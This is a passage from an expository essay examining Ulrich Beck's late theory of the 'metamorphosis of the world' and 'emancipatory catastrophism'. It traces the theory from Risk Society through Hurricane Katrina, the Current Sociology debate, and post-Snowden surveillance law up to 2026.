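# Ulrich Beck's The Metamorphosis of the World and the idea of emancipatory catastrophism

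## From the risk society to metamorphosis, 1986–2014

The "metamorphosis of the world" is the last theory of the German sociologist Ulrich Beck (1944–2015). Beck held that the expectation of global catastrophe, above all from climate change, has already changed how people see the world, live in it and govern it, whether or not the catastrophe arrives. He thought this change was partly good, because people who talk about a shared danger come to expect new things of one another and of their governments. He called this hopeful side of the theory "emancipatory catastrophism" and set it out in a 2015 journal article and in an unfinished book that his widow and colleagues published in 2016.

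Beck took his doctorate at the Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich in 1972 and later taught there as professor of sociology, with further posts in London and Paris. He became famous in 1986 with *Risikogesellschaft* (in English *Risk Society*, 1992), published in the year of the Chernobyl reactor accident. Mythen and Walklate (2016), in *Not knowing, emancipatory catastrophism and metamorphosis*, report that the book was translated into 35 languages and sold hundreds of thousands of copies. Green activists, risk analysts and policy makers took it up. Beck died of a heart attack on New Year's Day 2015, while walking in Munich with his wife, the sociologist Elisabeth Beck-Gernsheim, and discussing the manuscript of his last book with her.

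### The risk society and its vocabulary

*Risk Society* divides modern history into two periods. In Mythen and Walklate's summary, the dangers of the industrial period were fairly local and affected particular groups, and institutions could manage them. Science and technology then made famine and flood much less harmful in rich countries, but together with loosely regulated markets they also produced new dangers, such as nuclear accidents, global warming and financial crises. These cross borders, and no single state can contain them. Beck later called the result "world risk society".

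Such dangers are unintended side effects, and Beck's more unusual claim was that they are side effects of success. A power station that runs exactly as its engineers planned still emits carbon dioxide. Beck called the intended products of modernization, such as wealth and technology, "goods", and the harms that accumulate alongside them "bads". Earlier sociologists had studied how societies distribute the goods, but Beck wanted to know who gets the bads. His answer varied. He wrote that the great risks threaten rich and poor alike, but when critics objected that the poor are more exposed, he also agreed with them.

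In *How Climate Change Might Save the World*, an essay for *Harvard Design Magazine*, Beck defined global risk as the anticipation of catastrophe, not the catastrophe itself. His later theory depends on this definition. A flood happens to certain people in one place, but the expectation of floods can change how people act even if they have never seen one. Beck had not always distinguished risk from catastrophe so sharply. In 1986 he called the risk society a catastrophic society, but Mythen (2018) points out in *The Metamorphosis of the World: Society in Pupation?* that in his last book Beck insisted world risk society was no "catastrophe society". In a 1987 essay on Chernobyl, Beck used another term he would return to, "anthropological shock", for the lasting mark left on many minds by an event that seems to violate the basic terms of human life.

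In *Emancipatory catastrophism* (2015), Beck observed that the people who decide on emissions and the people who suffer from them belong to different worlds. A government or company does not have to answer to a farmer on another continent whose land floods, and the farmer has no say in the decision. Beck called this "organized irresponsibility". In *World at Risk* (2009), he had used the phrase slightly differently, to describe how authorities who have to appear in charge continue with safety measures that cannot control the danger.

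A sociologist who studies one country at a time will miss the connection between the emitter and the farmer. Beck called the habit of taking the nation-state as the natural unit of study "methodological nationalism". He proposed to replace it with a "methodological cosmopolitanism" whose unit would be the community of risk, meaning everyone a decision affects and the people who made it. Cosmopolitanism usually refers to the ideal of the world citizen. Beck used "cosmopolitization" for the actual entanglement of people across borders, which he described in *The Truth of Others* as "often undesired and mostly unintended". An organ donor and a transplant patient, for example, are tied together in this way, though they live in different countries and may know nothing of each other.

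Most of this was in place by 2009. From 2013 Beck led a climate change project funded by the European Research Council, "Methodological Cosmopolitanism – In the Laboratory of Climate Change", and on 8 July 2014 he gave a public lecture in Seoul that he revised into the 2015 article. There he said that the theory of world risk society had dealt with the negative side effects of goods, and that he would now deal with the positive side effects of bads. If talk of global danger gives people a sense of what they owe to strangers, the danger has produced something of common value that nobody planned. Beck had already wanted to consider self-destruction together with "the capacity for a new beginning" in *World at Risk*, but he left the new beginning as an open possibility in his older books and made it the thing to be explained only in the last ones.

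### Metamorphosis and other kinds of change

Beck thought he needed a new word to explain this, and he used *Verwandlung*, or metamorphosis, to mean a change in the frame through which people see, live in and govern the world. He described two inseparable processes, the production of goods and the production of bads. The more successfully goods are produced, the more bads accumulate, and the longer people dismiss the bads as collateral damage, the more powerful they become. An observer who looks at only one process sees either growth or pollution. Beck argued that only someone who looks at both can see that the world has become a different one and that new courses of action are open.

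He defined the word largely by what it excludes. The contrasts lie scattered over the article, the magazine essay and the book, Beck's *The Metamorphosis of the World* (2016), and together they come to this:

| Kind of change | Direction | Pace | What brings it about | Fate of the old order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social change | Often towards a promise of progress | Permanent | The normal working of modern society | Its basic certainties survive |
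| Evolution | Has an aim | Slow, steady, hard to notice | Beck names no agent | Develops by degrees |
| Revolution | From one state to another, according to a doctrine | Sudden, at one time and place | Ideology, armed force | Falls, and finds defenders who want it back |
| Transformation | Along one path, as from closed to open | Gradual | Reform, as in China after the Cultural Revolution | Opens up, but people still think in national terms |
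| Metamorphosis | None | Accelerating, faster than thought can follow | Side effects of successful modernization | Persists beside the new, without its old certainty |

In the entry on revolution, Beck draws the contrast he cared about most. Revolutions follow an "either-or" logic, such as the king or the republic, while metamorphosis follows a "both-and" logic, in which the old thing is still there but has also become something else. His example is the industry that fights climate policy. Its emissions keep producing the danger that drives change, so it advances the change it is trying to hold back. He rejected "transformation" for a more practical reason. The word was already used in the study of countries leaving socialism, and it implied a single road to a known destination.

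Some of these contrasts are weaker than they look. Evolution has an aim only in the older sociology of progress. Biologists since Darwin have used the word for a process without an aim, which is closer to metamorphosis than Beck allows. He also gives "nearly unrecognizable" as a mark of evolution, then says that metamorphosis mostly goes unrecognized too. Among the metamorphoses listed in the book's preface are the fall of the Berlin Wall, the attacks of 11 September 2001, Fukushima and Edward Snowden's disclosures about surveillance. These are datable events, which are hard to reconcile with a change that comes about quietly through everyday practice. The hijackers and Snowden also knew what they meant to do. Beck can reply that nobody intended the wider consequences, but that is true of most revolutions too.

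Beck's example from law shows what he meant by a change of "frame" more clearly than any of his definitions. In the magazine essay he recalled the principle that nobody may judge an act by a law that did not exist when the act took place. The murder of the Jews, as he put it, was permitted under Nazi rule and became a crime against humanity in hindsight. He wrote that the change went beyond the law to people's sense of what any state may do, and with it the meaning of what had already happened. The example also raises a problem for his claim elsewhere that power and coercion do not affect metamorphosis, because the victors of the war set up the Nuremberg court that gave this judgment its legal form.

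The book illustrates metamorphosis with two images. One comes from Franz Kafka's story *Die Verwandlung* (1915), which begins with the salesman Gregor Samsa waking up as a giant insect. Mythen compares Samsa's bewilderment to that of people whose accustomed values and ways of living have disappeared. The other image is the caterpillar. Gemma Curto (2016), reviewing the book for the British Society for Literature and Science, explains that the caterpillar cannot imagine the butterfly it will become, just as people now living cannot picture the order taking shape around them. The two images do not fit together very well. Samsa's change is sudden, has no cause and leads to misery, whereas a caterpillar follows a fixed programme with a known outcome. Beck denied that metamorphosis has a destination, so Kafka's story conveys his meaning better.

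### The Copernican turn 2.0

Beck's readers disagree about a third image, the "Copernican Turn 2.0". Mythen takes it to mean the tendency to treat the nation-state as the fixed star around which the world rotates, while Curto takes it to mean the shift away from that view. The book supports Curto's reading. Beck wrote there that the nations now circle "the new fixed stars: 'world' and 'humanity'". The nation-centred picture, which he equated with methodological nationalism, corresponds to the old astronomy, in which the sun goes round the earth.

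Beck qualified the comparison with Copernicus. The old astronomers had always been wrong, because the earth went round the sun all along. The nation-centred picture, on his account, fitted the world of sovereign states fairly well and became false when that world changed. The second Copernican turn therefore happens first in what people do, rather than in what they think. Nations survive it, but they have to find a new place in a world of common dangers and porous borders.

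This is why Beck separated doctrines from "spaces of action". People may believe what they like about the nation, but to get anything done they have to use means that cross borders. Opponents of the European Union sit in the European Parliament because otherwise they would not matter, and religious fundamentalists who detest the modern world spread their message on digital platforms. Beck even wrote that a builder who insists on German workers at German wages will go bankrupt.

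Beck's favourite illustration of the turn is the rising sea. The ordinary map of inequality shows the borders between rich and poor countries and the class divisions within each country. Beck argued that rising water creates a new map, on which the important line is height above sea level. The example includes each part of his theory. The emissions that warm the oceans are a by-product of industrial success. The people who profited from them and the people who live on low ground are often in different countries, which is an instance of what Beck called organized irresponsibility. The new map starts to matter before the water arrives, as soon as a buyer or an insurer asks how high a house stands.

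Elevation determines who is exposed to the sea, but who drowns or has to move still depends heavily on money and citizenship. About a quarter of the Netherlands lies below sea level, and the Dutch live there safely behind dikes that a rich and competent state maintains. Much of Bangladesh lies barely above sea level, and Bangladeshis have far less protection. Beck knew this, and the concept of "risk class" in his last writings joins a person's exposure to their class position. But the corrected example shows only that elevation matters alongside wealth and national borders, which is a more modest result than a new way of conceiving the world.

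### Telling metamorphosis from ordinary change

The sea-level case raises a difficulty for the whole theory. Beck wrote in the article that metamorphosis happens to everyone and that people therefore fail to see its importance, or fail to see it at all. He added that it leaves wide gaps in knowledge, and that already having the right word for it would contradict the theory. People noticing a great change would thus count as evidence for metamorphosis, but their failure to notice one would not count against it.

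Beck dealt with contrary evidence in much the same way. By then, hundreds of surveys had found people returning to nationalist attitudes. In the German edition, *Die Metamorphose der Welt* (2017), he accepted that the surveys might well be right about what people think, but set them aside because they do not measure what people do. He argued that nationalists who want to defend their nation must plan and act across borders, and so advance the metamorphosis they oppose. The distinction between belief and action is fair, and survey researchers should keep it in mind, but Beck's use of it makes every opponent count as evidence for the theory. Even failure cannot count against it, since Beck wrote in the magazine essay that an actual climate catastrophe would also be a metamorphosis, of the worst kind.

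Ana María Vara, one of five scholars whose comments the journal printed with the article, asked Beck what criteria would show that a metamorphosis was under way. Her example was the relation between former colonies and the countries that once ruled them. In his *Author's reply* (2015), Beck conceded that his thinking on that subject was "underdeveloped" and that metamorphosis "may be reversible". He also noted the huge difference between change that happens without being recognized and much talk of change while little happens, but he did not say how an observer could tell the two apart.

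His claim about action can at least be tested. If those who act only within their own country lose out, firms, parties and scholars with foreign ties should do better than those without, and the gap should widen. The builder's bankruptcy is an exaggeration, since plenty of firms live from local trade. But even a result that supported the claim would not establish metamorphosis, because more cross-border activity might only be ordinary social change. Merchants, migrants and empires worked across borders on a vast scale before 1914, in the heyday of the nation-state.

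Beck gives a better criterion in the same reply, where he says that in a metamorphosis institutions function and fail at once. They do their work perfectly well by the old standard, but people count them as failures because the standard has changed. In ordinary change people argue over whether a ministry or a court does its job well, whereas in a metamorphosis the job itself would be different. A flood authority that had kept every promise to its own citizens, for example, would also have to justify itself to people abroad or not yet born. A researcher could read planning rules, judgments and party programmes from before and after the danger became a public matter, and see what standard each side used. The standard has changed if opponents of climate policy begin to defend themselves in terms of harm to foreigners and later generations, but not if only those who always wanted such a standard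 use it.

Two findings would count heavily against Beck. The first would be that the new standard faded once newspapers turned to other subjects. Because Beck allowed for reversal, his theory would need a criterion for how long a standard must last before the change counts as epochal. The second would be that the standard was created by campaigners, lawyers and officials who had wanted it from the start. Beck partly admits this possibility when he writes that reflection after a shock needs groups to interpret it. If those groups intend the new norm, metamorphosis is much closer to ordinary politics, even if nobody intended the danger.

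Mythen, a sympathetic reader, leaves open whether the world is in metamorphosis or merely in transition, and suggests treating the theory as an invitation to imagine. This is a generous reading of an unfinished book, but Beck claimed more for the theory. He told his commentators that emancipatory catastrophism was an empirical fact and already happening, and he cited what Americans wrote after Hurricane Katrina as evidence.

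## The 2015 article: how the expectation of catastrophe is said to create norms

In *Current Sociology*, Beck argues that the expectation of a global catastrophe creates new norms in three steps. First, the prospect violates norms so basic that nobody had written them down. Second, this violation causes an anthropological shock. Third, a period of public reflection follows, which Beck calls "social catharsis". This reflection produces a new "normative horizon", the range of things people expect and demand as just, whether or not the law provides them.

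### From violation to a new horizon

In the first step, Beck assumes that people hold strong norms without thinking about them. Parents take it for granted, for example, that their grandchildren will have somewhere to live, and a forecast that their town will be under water violates that belief years before any flood. Beck wrote that these norms depend on the traditions of each part of the world, but he did not list them.

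Beck defined the shock of the second step as the feeling of many populations that a horrendous event has left "indelible marks" on their consciousness and changed their future for good. He took this almost word for word from the American sociologist Jeffrey Alexander's definition of "cultural trauma" in *Culture, Trauma, Morality and Solidarity*. Alexander writes of the members of a collectivity, whose future identity changes. Beck replaced the collectivity with "many populations" and dropped the word "identity", so that a concept for the memory of particular groups could cover a danger to everyone.

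Catharsis usually means the release of strong emotion, as in the audience of a tragedy. In Beck's more intellectual version, people connect problems they had thought of separately and ask who is responsible. In the magazine essay, Beck also argued that people should start to care about strangers because nobody can escape a global danger alone, so they have to save others to save themselves. He called this "cosmopolitan egoism". The reasoning is sound for a danger that threatens everyone, but much weaker where the rich can buy protection.

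The new horizon also leads people to reconsider past decisions in light of the future they now fear. Beck saw that such judgments could become petty. He mocked a climate morality in which people count the methane from each cow and hold divorce against a couple because two households use more energy than one.

### Norms as facts

Beck wanted a critical theory that takes its standards from what people already expect, which a researcher can study like any other fact. He insisted that he was not telling anyone what to value. He borrowed Max Weber's term "value relations" (*Wertbeziehungen*), which rests on a distinction between relating a subject to a value and passing judgement on it. A historian may study the French Revolution because it matters to the value of liberty, without praising or condemning it. For Weber, value relations guide the researcher's choice of subject, but Beck used the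 term to mean that people in the society under study actually measure their institutions against a value such as climate justice.

Beck not only described such expectations but endorsed them, writing that they give critics a standpoint from which to attack "technocratic" climate policy, with its trust in green growth and new technology. But an expectation being widely held does not show that it should prevail. Voters who expect their government to turn away people fleeing from floods also have a normative horizon, and a sociologist could document it by the same methods. Beck needed a value judgement of his own to call one horizon emancipatory and not the other.

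In the magazine essay, Beck openly gave advice. Blaise Pascal had argued that it is prudent to believe in God, because the believer wins if God exists and loses nothing otherwise. Beck similarly argued that even those who deny man-made climate change have good practical reasons to accept it, since the response may improve the world anyway. The parallel is poor, because Pascal's believer is supposed to lose nothing, while Beck described the necessary changes as overwhelming in scale.

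### Hurricane Katrina

Beck's main evidence is Hurricane Katrina, which hit Louisiana on 29 August 2005. Levees failed, most of New Orleans flooded, and poor Black residents suffered especially badly. Beck never says which unwritten norm the storm violated, though an obvious candidate is the belief that a rich country will rescue its citizens whatever their colour. He assumes the shock happened and looks for its effects in what people wrote afterwards. The catharsis, in his account, was that Americans connected two subjects they used to discuss separately, ecological danger and the history of racism.

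Beck's prime example is a 2007 article by Quincy Thomas Stewart and Rashawn Ray, who wrote of a "race flood" that had affected American lives since colonial times. They argued that race had entered the country's institutions, just as the water entered the houses of New Orleans, and that it shapes people's chances in life through those institutions.

Researchers had long known that floods harm some groups more than others, but Beck wrote that nobody had presented flooding as a matter of environmental justice until Katrina. That cause had begun in the United States with protests against toxic waste in Black neighbourhoods. A small literature on flooding and environmental justice followed the hurricane, from which Beck cited a book on the rebuilding of New Orleans, a study of altitude and race in southern American cities and another on resettlement in Cape Town. He relied on the geographer Gordon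 Walker for the last step, the emergence of a global horizon. In 2009 Walker had listed places to which the environmental justice frame had spread, including South Africa, Taiwan, Sweden and New Zealand.

Walker's list is poor evidence for an effect of Katrina. Three of its nine works appeared before 2005 and two in the year of the storm, so ideas about environmental justice were evidently already spreading between countries before Katrina. The works' subjects include the health of South African farm workers, nuclear waste in Taiwan and the air that Swedish children breathe. Only one, on river management in Australia, comes close to the subject of flooding.

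The claim about floods is stronger but has a similar problem. Walker and Burningham (2011), in *Flood Risk, Vulnerability and Environmental Justice*, agree that researchers had only recently begun to treat flooding as a question of justice. But British researchers had probably begun before Katrina. REF's *Social inequality and vulnerability*, a case study from the national assessment of British university research, lists a 2005 article, "Environmental inequality and flood hazard". In April 2006 the Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, published a report on flooding, inequality and justice by Walker, Burningham and colleagues (2006). Academic work often takes a year or more to reach print, so both projects were most likely under way when Katrina struck.

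Beck also moved too quickly from racial justice to global justice. The works he cites on Hurricane Katrina itself are about the United States. A reader could conclude from them that the American state failed in its duty to its Black citizens without concluding that Americans owe anything to Bangladeshis. Beck wrote that Katrina made the link between climate change and global justice obvious, but he did not show that anyone drew that link because of Katrina.

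This evidence all concerns how scholars and activists wrote about floods, and Mythen doubts that Katrina tangibly changed how wealth or security is distributed between social and ethnic groups in the United States. Beck could reply that expectations change before institutions do. A rough check is possible in England, where twenty years have passed since the 2006 report. The Environment Agency's *Tackling flood risk inequality* (2026) estimates that 11.3 million people in England live in areas at risk of flooding, and that more than 2.5 million of them live in the most deprived fifth of neighbourhoods. That is about 22 per cent of those at risk, slightly above an even share of 20 per cent, but the figure rises to about a third in coastal areas at risk.

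The agency now promises at least 20 per cent of its investment in flood and coastal defence to the most deprived communities, and at least 40 per cent to the two most deprived groups. If each group is a fifth of the population, as in the risk figures, the rule guarantees deprived areas only about their share by population. Even so, a public authority has adopted fairness between rich and poor areas as a standard for its spending, which is the kind of change Beck's theory predicts. But the standard applies only within England. The agency also adopted it after more than two decades of its own research on the subject, so it looks more like the result of patient official work than of a shock.

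### Hiroshima and the Holocaust

In the magazine essay, Beck added two older cases, each with the slogan "never again". He wrote that nobody understood the power of nuclear weapons before Hiroshima, and that the sense of violation afterwards created strong political pressure to prevent another such attack. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since the bombing of Nagasaki three days after Hiroshima. But the nuclear powers built tens of thousands of them, and fear of retaliation explains their restraint at least as well as a new norm does. In his article, Beck also quoted the Korean sociologist Sang-Jin Han, who named Japan as an obvious case of a country that has yet to come to terms with its past. This complicates the Hiroshima example, because the shock of the bombing did not lead the Japanese to reflect on everything the war had involved.

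The other case is the retroactive judgment of the murder of the Jews. Beck leaves out how long the change in what he called people's "social horizons" took. The Nuremberg court gave its judgment in 1946, but people took decades to see the murders as they do now. Alexander recounts that in 1945 American soldiers in the liberated camps often had more sympathy for the German officials they had arrested than for the survivors, and that for years the public blamed only the Nazis. Wider identification with the victims came through memoirs, dramatizations of Anne Frank's life in the 1950s and the television series *Holocaust*, which a hundred million Americans watched in 1978. The trial of Adolf Eichmann in 1961 made the perpetrators begin to look like ordinary people. West Germans needed three generations to accept a broader responsibility.

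Both cases, like Katrina, are catastrophes that happened, whereas Beck's thesis is about catastrophes that people expect. The difference matters because, as Blok (2015) points out in *Towards cosmopolitan middle-range theorizing*, a future risk is not yet a present catastrophe, and this gap may lead people to mobilize and form new expectations. Beck might have replied that "never again" is also about the future, because a disaster in one place becomes a foretaste of others. He did write that films, comics and novels about catastrophe affect how people perceive a real one. On this reading, expectation plays a part, but a real disaster still has to start the process.

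The Montreal Protocol of 1987 would have been a better example for Beck. Governments agreed to cut the production of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, largely because scientists predicted many more skin cancers in later decades. But diplomats negotiated that norm, and Beck's theory does not easily explain norms that people create on purpose.

### The work of carrier groups

Beck wrote that metamorphosis is "not affected by power, coercion, agency, ideology, or democracy". Two pages later he warned that catharsis does not happen automatically. It is the product of "carrier groups", such as activists who bear witness to the suffering of people far away. These groups have to persuade the public of what the threat is, who its victims are and how those victims are connected to everyone else. They also have to say who is responsible and what others should do.

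Carrier groups are central to Alexander's theory too. The Perpetrator Studies Network's *Toward a Theory of Cultural Trauma* (2019) summarizes his view that events are "not inherently traumatic", and that a group must first claim a trauma and put the claim to an audience. The claim may fail, and Alexander stresses that societies often refuse to recognize the suffering of others or put the blame for it elsewhere. Beck remarked in passing that Alexander's model was different and had "opposite consequences", without explaining the difference. But because Beck also made catharsis depend on carrier groups, he had to allow for the same failures. After a flood, the group that wins the argument may be one that blames the victims or wants a higher wall around its own district.

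Beck's two statements can be partly reconciled. The opportunity for a new norm is a side effect, since people did not emit carbon dioxide in order to create concern for strangers. But American environmental justice activists worked deliberately to establish the norm itself, by getting people to see the flooding of New Orleans as a racial injustice. When Beck says that talk of bads produces common goods as a side effect, he does not distinguish the opportunity from the use people make of it.

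### The exchange in *Current Sociology*

Vara (2016) recalls in *A un año de la muerte de Ulrich Beck* that all five commentators had spoken at a workshop at Seoul National University, where researchers from East Asia joined members of Beck's climate project.

Asayama (2014), in *Catastrophism toward opening up or closing down*, pointed out that fear of catastrophe can instead feed hopes of a technical fix through geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet, for example with reflective particles in the upper atmosphere. He called this kind of catastrophism "apocalyptic", in contrast to Beck's emancipatory kind. If the climate may soon pass a tipping point and emission cuts come too slowly, advocates of geoengineering can present it as an emergency measure. Asayama's objection concerns the central claim of Beck's theory, because both kinds of catastrophism begin with the same expectation.

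Beck agreed that the same danger can lead to opposite responses. He suggested calling the alternative to emancipatory catastrophism "technocratic catastrophism" and admitted that it might win. His best argument against it was that its supporters ignore the new harms geoengineering would cause and the resistance these would provoke. If a few states cooled the planet and the rains then failed elsewhere, the farmers affected would have had no say in the decision, which would be another case of organized irresponsibility. He also objected that the technocrats were pursuing a normative project without realizing it, whereas emancipatory catastrophism "is an empirical fact". But this does not distinguish the two, because people who demand geoengineering are also talking about bads, and a sociologist can observe their demands just as easily.

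Ana María Vara's comment was about lithium, which is used in the batteries of electric cars. Argentina, Bolivia and Chile share enormous deposits of it. As Vara describes the usual arrangement, these countries supply the raw material, and industrial countries turn it into batteries and cars and sell them back. Latin America had traded its resources on such terms under colonial rule and after independence. She asked what would make the lithium trade a case of cosmopolitization rather than the old dependence, and suggested that the weaker countries would need the power to negotiate terms and recognition of their right to aspire to equality. The example is awkward for Beck because electric cars are a response to climate change, so the global risk increases demand for a raw material and may strengthen the inequality it is supposed to call into question.

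Beck replied that his theory and the older theories of dependency describe the same unequal relations, but that what colonizers regarded as natural now counts as a political wrong under norms of equality upheld by human rights institutions and their advocates. Inequality might even grow in the meantime. He accepted Vara's point that this change of values is necessary but not sufficient, and that the former colonizers must also come to depend on the growing power of the former colonies. This was a large concession, because he had written that power does not affect metamorphosis.

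It is also doubtful that global risk created the demand for equality. In Global Dialogue's *Ulrich Beck in Latin America* (2015), Vara notes that Beck at first seemed to think people in developing countries accepted polluting factories as a condition of success. She counters with a 1930 poem in which the Cuban writer Nicolás Guillén attacked the American owners of the sugar fields. Latin Americans protested in this way long before climate change became a public concern. Concern about climate change may have brought them new listeners, but that is a smaller effect than creating a norm.

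In his comment on Beck's method, Anders Blok proposed to call it "cosmopolitan middle-range theorizing", after the American sociologist Robert K. Merton, who used "middle range" for theories that explain a limited class of events and that research can test. Beck was delighted, and joked that Blok had shown him he was more German than he thought, since German theorists prize systems. Yet he also wanted to go "beyond Merton" and join his concepts into an architecture that would explain the metamorphosis of the world as a whole. This gives up much of what makes middle-range theory useful. A middle-range theory of catharsis would specify the conditions under which a shock leads people to connect a flood with injustice, and those under which they look for a scapegoat, but Beck named no such conditions.

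In *Transportation disasters, financial crises, and beyond*, Mao (2015) warned that communities of risk may weaken when people have unequal power to define the risk. Young-Hee Shim applied the theory to rural Korean bachelors who marry foreign women. Beck liked this case because nobody would have expected metamorphosis there.

In the same reply, Beck called emancipatory catastrophism a fact and conceded that metamorphosis may be reversible. Both can be true, since a norm can exist now and disappear later, but only if the fact is just that some people now expect justice across borders and say so. In the article, Beck counted such expectations as real even where they fail "at conferences and in politics", and evidence for them is easy to find. But "emancipatory" also implies that people in danger gain some power over those who endanger them. On this point, Beck warned Vara that powerful states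 might turn cosmopolitization to their own ends as soon as climate change began to hurt their interests. Even the article's most hopeful passage, on a "rebirth of modernity", consists largely of questions and sentences that begin with "perhaps".

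## The 2016 book: digital risk, inequality, cities and generations

Beck planned *The Metamorphosis of the World* as the first volume of a trilogy. Mythen notes that it was also the first book he wrote alone in English. He finished a draft in December 2014 and sent it to Polity Press, and the first readers' comments reached him a few days before he died. Beck-Gernsheim recalls in her foreword that some of the comments irritated him at first. On their last walk he was already trying out new ideas in response, but she could later remember only fragments of what he had said.

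She completed the book with the Cambridge sociologist John Thompson and Albert Gröber, the coordinator of Beck's climate project. Every chapter had open questions, such as metaphors nobody could explain and arguments whose source nobody knew. Thompson helped interpret unfinished sentences and complete paragraphs that broke off, while Gröber tracked down quotations and did most of the work on the bibliography. Some of the wording is therefore theirs, so readers should not rely too heavily on any single phrase.

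The book has three parts. The first sets out the theory in four chapters. The second applies it in seven chapters on inequality, the invisibility and visibility of risks, emancipatory catastrophism, digital surveillance, relations between states, and cities. The third is a single chapter on generations.

Beck distinguished three kinds of metamorphosis, which he had already listed in his reply to the commentators. In categorical metamorphosis, basic concepts such as class take on new meanings, so that people see the world differently. Institutional metamorphosis concerns how people live in the world, among institutions that function and fail at once. Normative-political metamorphosis, which includes emancipatory catastrophism, concerns how they imagine and conduct politics. One kind can occur without the others. For example, people can adopt a new norm while institutions carry on much as before,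 and Beck's chapter on digital risk is a good place to look for cases of this.

### Digital freedom risk

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency. The documents described Prism, a programme through which the agency obtained emails and other data from American internet companies. In his 2013 essay *The Digital Freedom Risk*, Beck added surveillance to his list of global risks, alongside climate change, nuclear energy, finance and terrorism.

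The catastrophe in this case would be complete control of information across the world, and Beck thought it would normally happen "without anyone noticing". Unlike a reactor explosion, a perfect system of surveillance gives no visible sign, because the people who run it keep it secret and the people under it go on using their phones. The closer the system gets to perfection, the harder it is to see. Chernobyl and Fukushima started public debates about nuclear power, but no accident could start one about surveillance. That debate began only when an insider turned the agency's own methods of controlling information against it.

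The Snowden case suits Beck's thesis better than Hurricane Katrina does, since people objected to a catastrophe that had not yet happened. In the EUROPP interview *Five minutes with Ulrich Beck* (2014), he said that this anticipation gave people hope and made them feel justified in resisting. But Snowden disclosed programmes that were already running, and much of the anger was about what the NSA had done, not what it might do.

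Beck called digital freedom the most fragile of the global risks because its loss does not hurt. A flood victim loses a house, but someone whose messages an agency has copied feels nothing and may never find out. This is true of most people in liberal democracies, but not of a dissident whom the police arrest because of a private message. Human Rights Watch documented that Chinese police in Xinjiang used a data platform to pick out people for investigation and detention. Surveillance, like flooding, badly harms some groups and not others, so Beck's own question of who gets the "bads" applies to it too.

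The risk also competes with others for attention. In the essay, Beck wrote that terrorism "beats" the violation of digital freedom. In the interview, he spoke of a competition between the "giants of risk" and recalled how NSA officials had justified their methods before Congress. They said that instead of searching a haystack for a needle, they had decided to take the whole haystack.

Beck then asked who might keep the danger in public view. He wrote that relying on the democratic state would be like asking the fox to look after the chickens, since governments ran the surveillance together with digital companies. He had little hope of users either, because they had come to treat digital media almost as an extra sense. The remaining candidates were courts, parliaments and data protection officers. Beck thought Europe's were excellent but wrote that they "fail, even if they work". For example,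 Article 10 of the German constitution protects the secrecy of post and telecommunications, but a German judge who applies it correctly cannot stop a US agency from reading a German's email.

Beck called the new digital power an empire, though it needs no soldiers and does not try to integrate distant territories. It is also unusually easy to damage, as a single person, Edward Snowden, had shown. Beck therefore wondered whether the law should oblige digital companies to accept a union of whistleblowers and a professional duty to resist.

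Beck's main remedy was a global human right to data protection and digital freedom. He rejected encryption as a substitute because it leaves each person to solve a global problem alone. He admitted that no international body could enforce such a right. But he hoped that shock at its violation would create the norm afterwards, and that movements in different countries would join together to demand it.

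### What changed after Snowden

The United Nations soon came close to what Beck had asked for. On 18 December 2013 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on "the right to privacy in the digital age" without a vote. It declared that people have the same rights online as offline. Brazil and Germany had proposed it after reports that the NSA had spied on their leaders. The two states thus did what Beck thought states would not do, although Germany's own foreign intelligence service worked closely with the NSA. The resolution is not binding, and a 1966 UN covenant already forbade arbitrary interference with privacy and correspondence. The United States, however, holds that the covenant does not govern what it does to people abroad.

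European courts went further. Maximilian Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained in 2013 that Facebook was sending his data to a country where the NSA could access it. In 2015 the European Court of Justice struck down the arrangement under which thousands of companies made such transfers, and in 2020 it struck down the replacement. In the second case, the judges found that American law did not limit the surveillance of foreigners to what was necessary and gave Europeans no effective way to challenge it in court. Beck had named this court among the institutions that fail even if they work. Its power to forbid companies to export data gave it some influence in Washington, though it could not give orders to the NSA. In 2022 President Biden ordered new limits on surveillance and set up a body to review complaints from abroad, after which the European Commission allowed the transfers again.

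The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, in force since May 2018, also weakens the claim that legal powers stop at the border. It applies to foreign companies that sell to people in the EU or track their behaviour, and it allows fines of up to four per cent of worldwide turnover. The Commission proposed it in January 2012, before Snowden's disclosures in 2013, so it owes less to them than its start date suggests, although they did help its supporters against the companies lobbying to weaken it. The regulation does not cover national security, so it restricts how companies such as Facebook use personal data but does not restrict spy agencies.

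The best evidence for Beck's theory comes from the German constitution, which he had treated as outdated. In May 2020 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that Article 10 also protects foreigners abroad from the German intelligence service. Foreign journalists had brought the case with support from a press freedom group. The judges required a national agency to justify itself to people outside the nation, which is the kind of new standard Beck's theory predicts, although they did not give Germans any protection from the NSA.

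American lawmakers have mostly kept to the old one. The USA FREEDOM Act of June 2015 ended the NSA's bulk collection of phone records, leaving them with the phone companies and requiring the agency to get a court's approval for specific searches. This was a real change in practice, but it responded to anger about spying on Americans. The law left intact Prism's legal basis, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets agencies make US providers hand over the communications of foreigners outside the country.

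Congress renewed Section 702 in 2018 and 2024 but let it lapse on 12 June 2026, though the surveillance continued. *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) explains that a federal court authorizes the collection for a year at a time, and that it may continue until that authorization expires, even if the law lapses first. The court had last approved it in March. According to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), the heads of the intelligence services and the attorney general asked Congress in November to restore the law, and by 18 November nobody had settled whether the restoration would go into the annual defence bill.

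The main dispute is whether officials should need a warrant to search the collected material for Americans' communications. In *The 702 Ultimatum*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Guariglia (2026) opposed any renewal without a warrant requirement. Such a requirement would not protect the foreigners whom the agencies target. Their number rose from about 89,000 in 2013 to more than 290,000 in 2024, by the US government's count. Beck had complained in the interview that American officials defended the NSA by saying constitutional rights were basically for Americans. The argument in Congress still rests largely on that assumption thirteen years after Snowden's disclosures.

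The norm has therefore changed more than the practice, and more in Europe than in the United States. Even in Europe the change is uneven, since Britain gave the bulk interception of messages an explicit legal basis in 2016. One of the largest practical changes came from encryption, the method Beck dismissed. In April 2016 WhatsApp finished encrypting its billion users' messages by default, so the company could no longer read them. Users did not have to protect themselves individually, and they got the same protection regardless of nationality. Agencies can still learn a good deal from who writes to whom, and can break into individual phones.

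### Risk-class and the power to define risks

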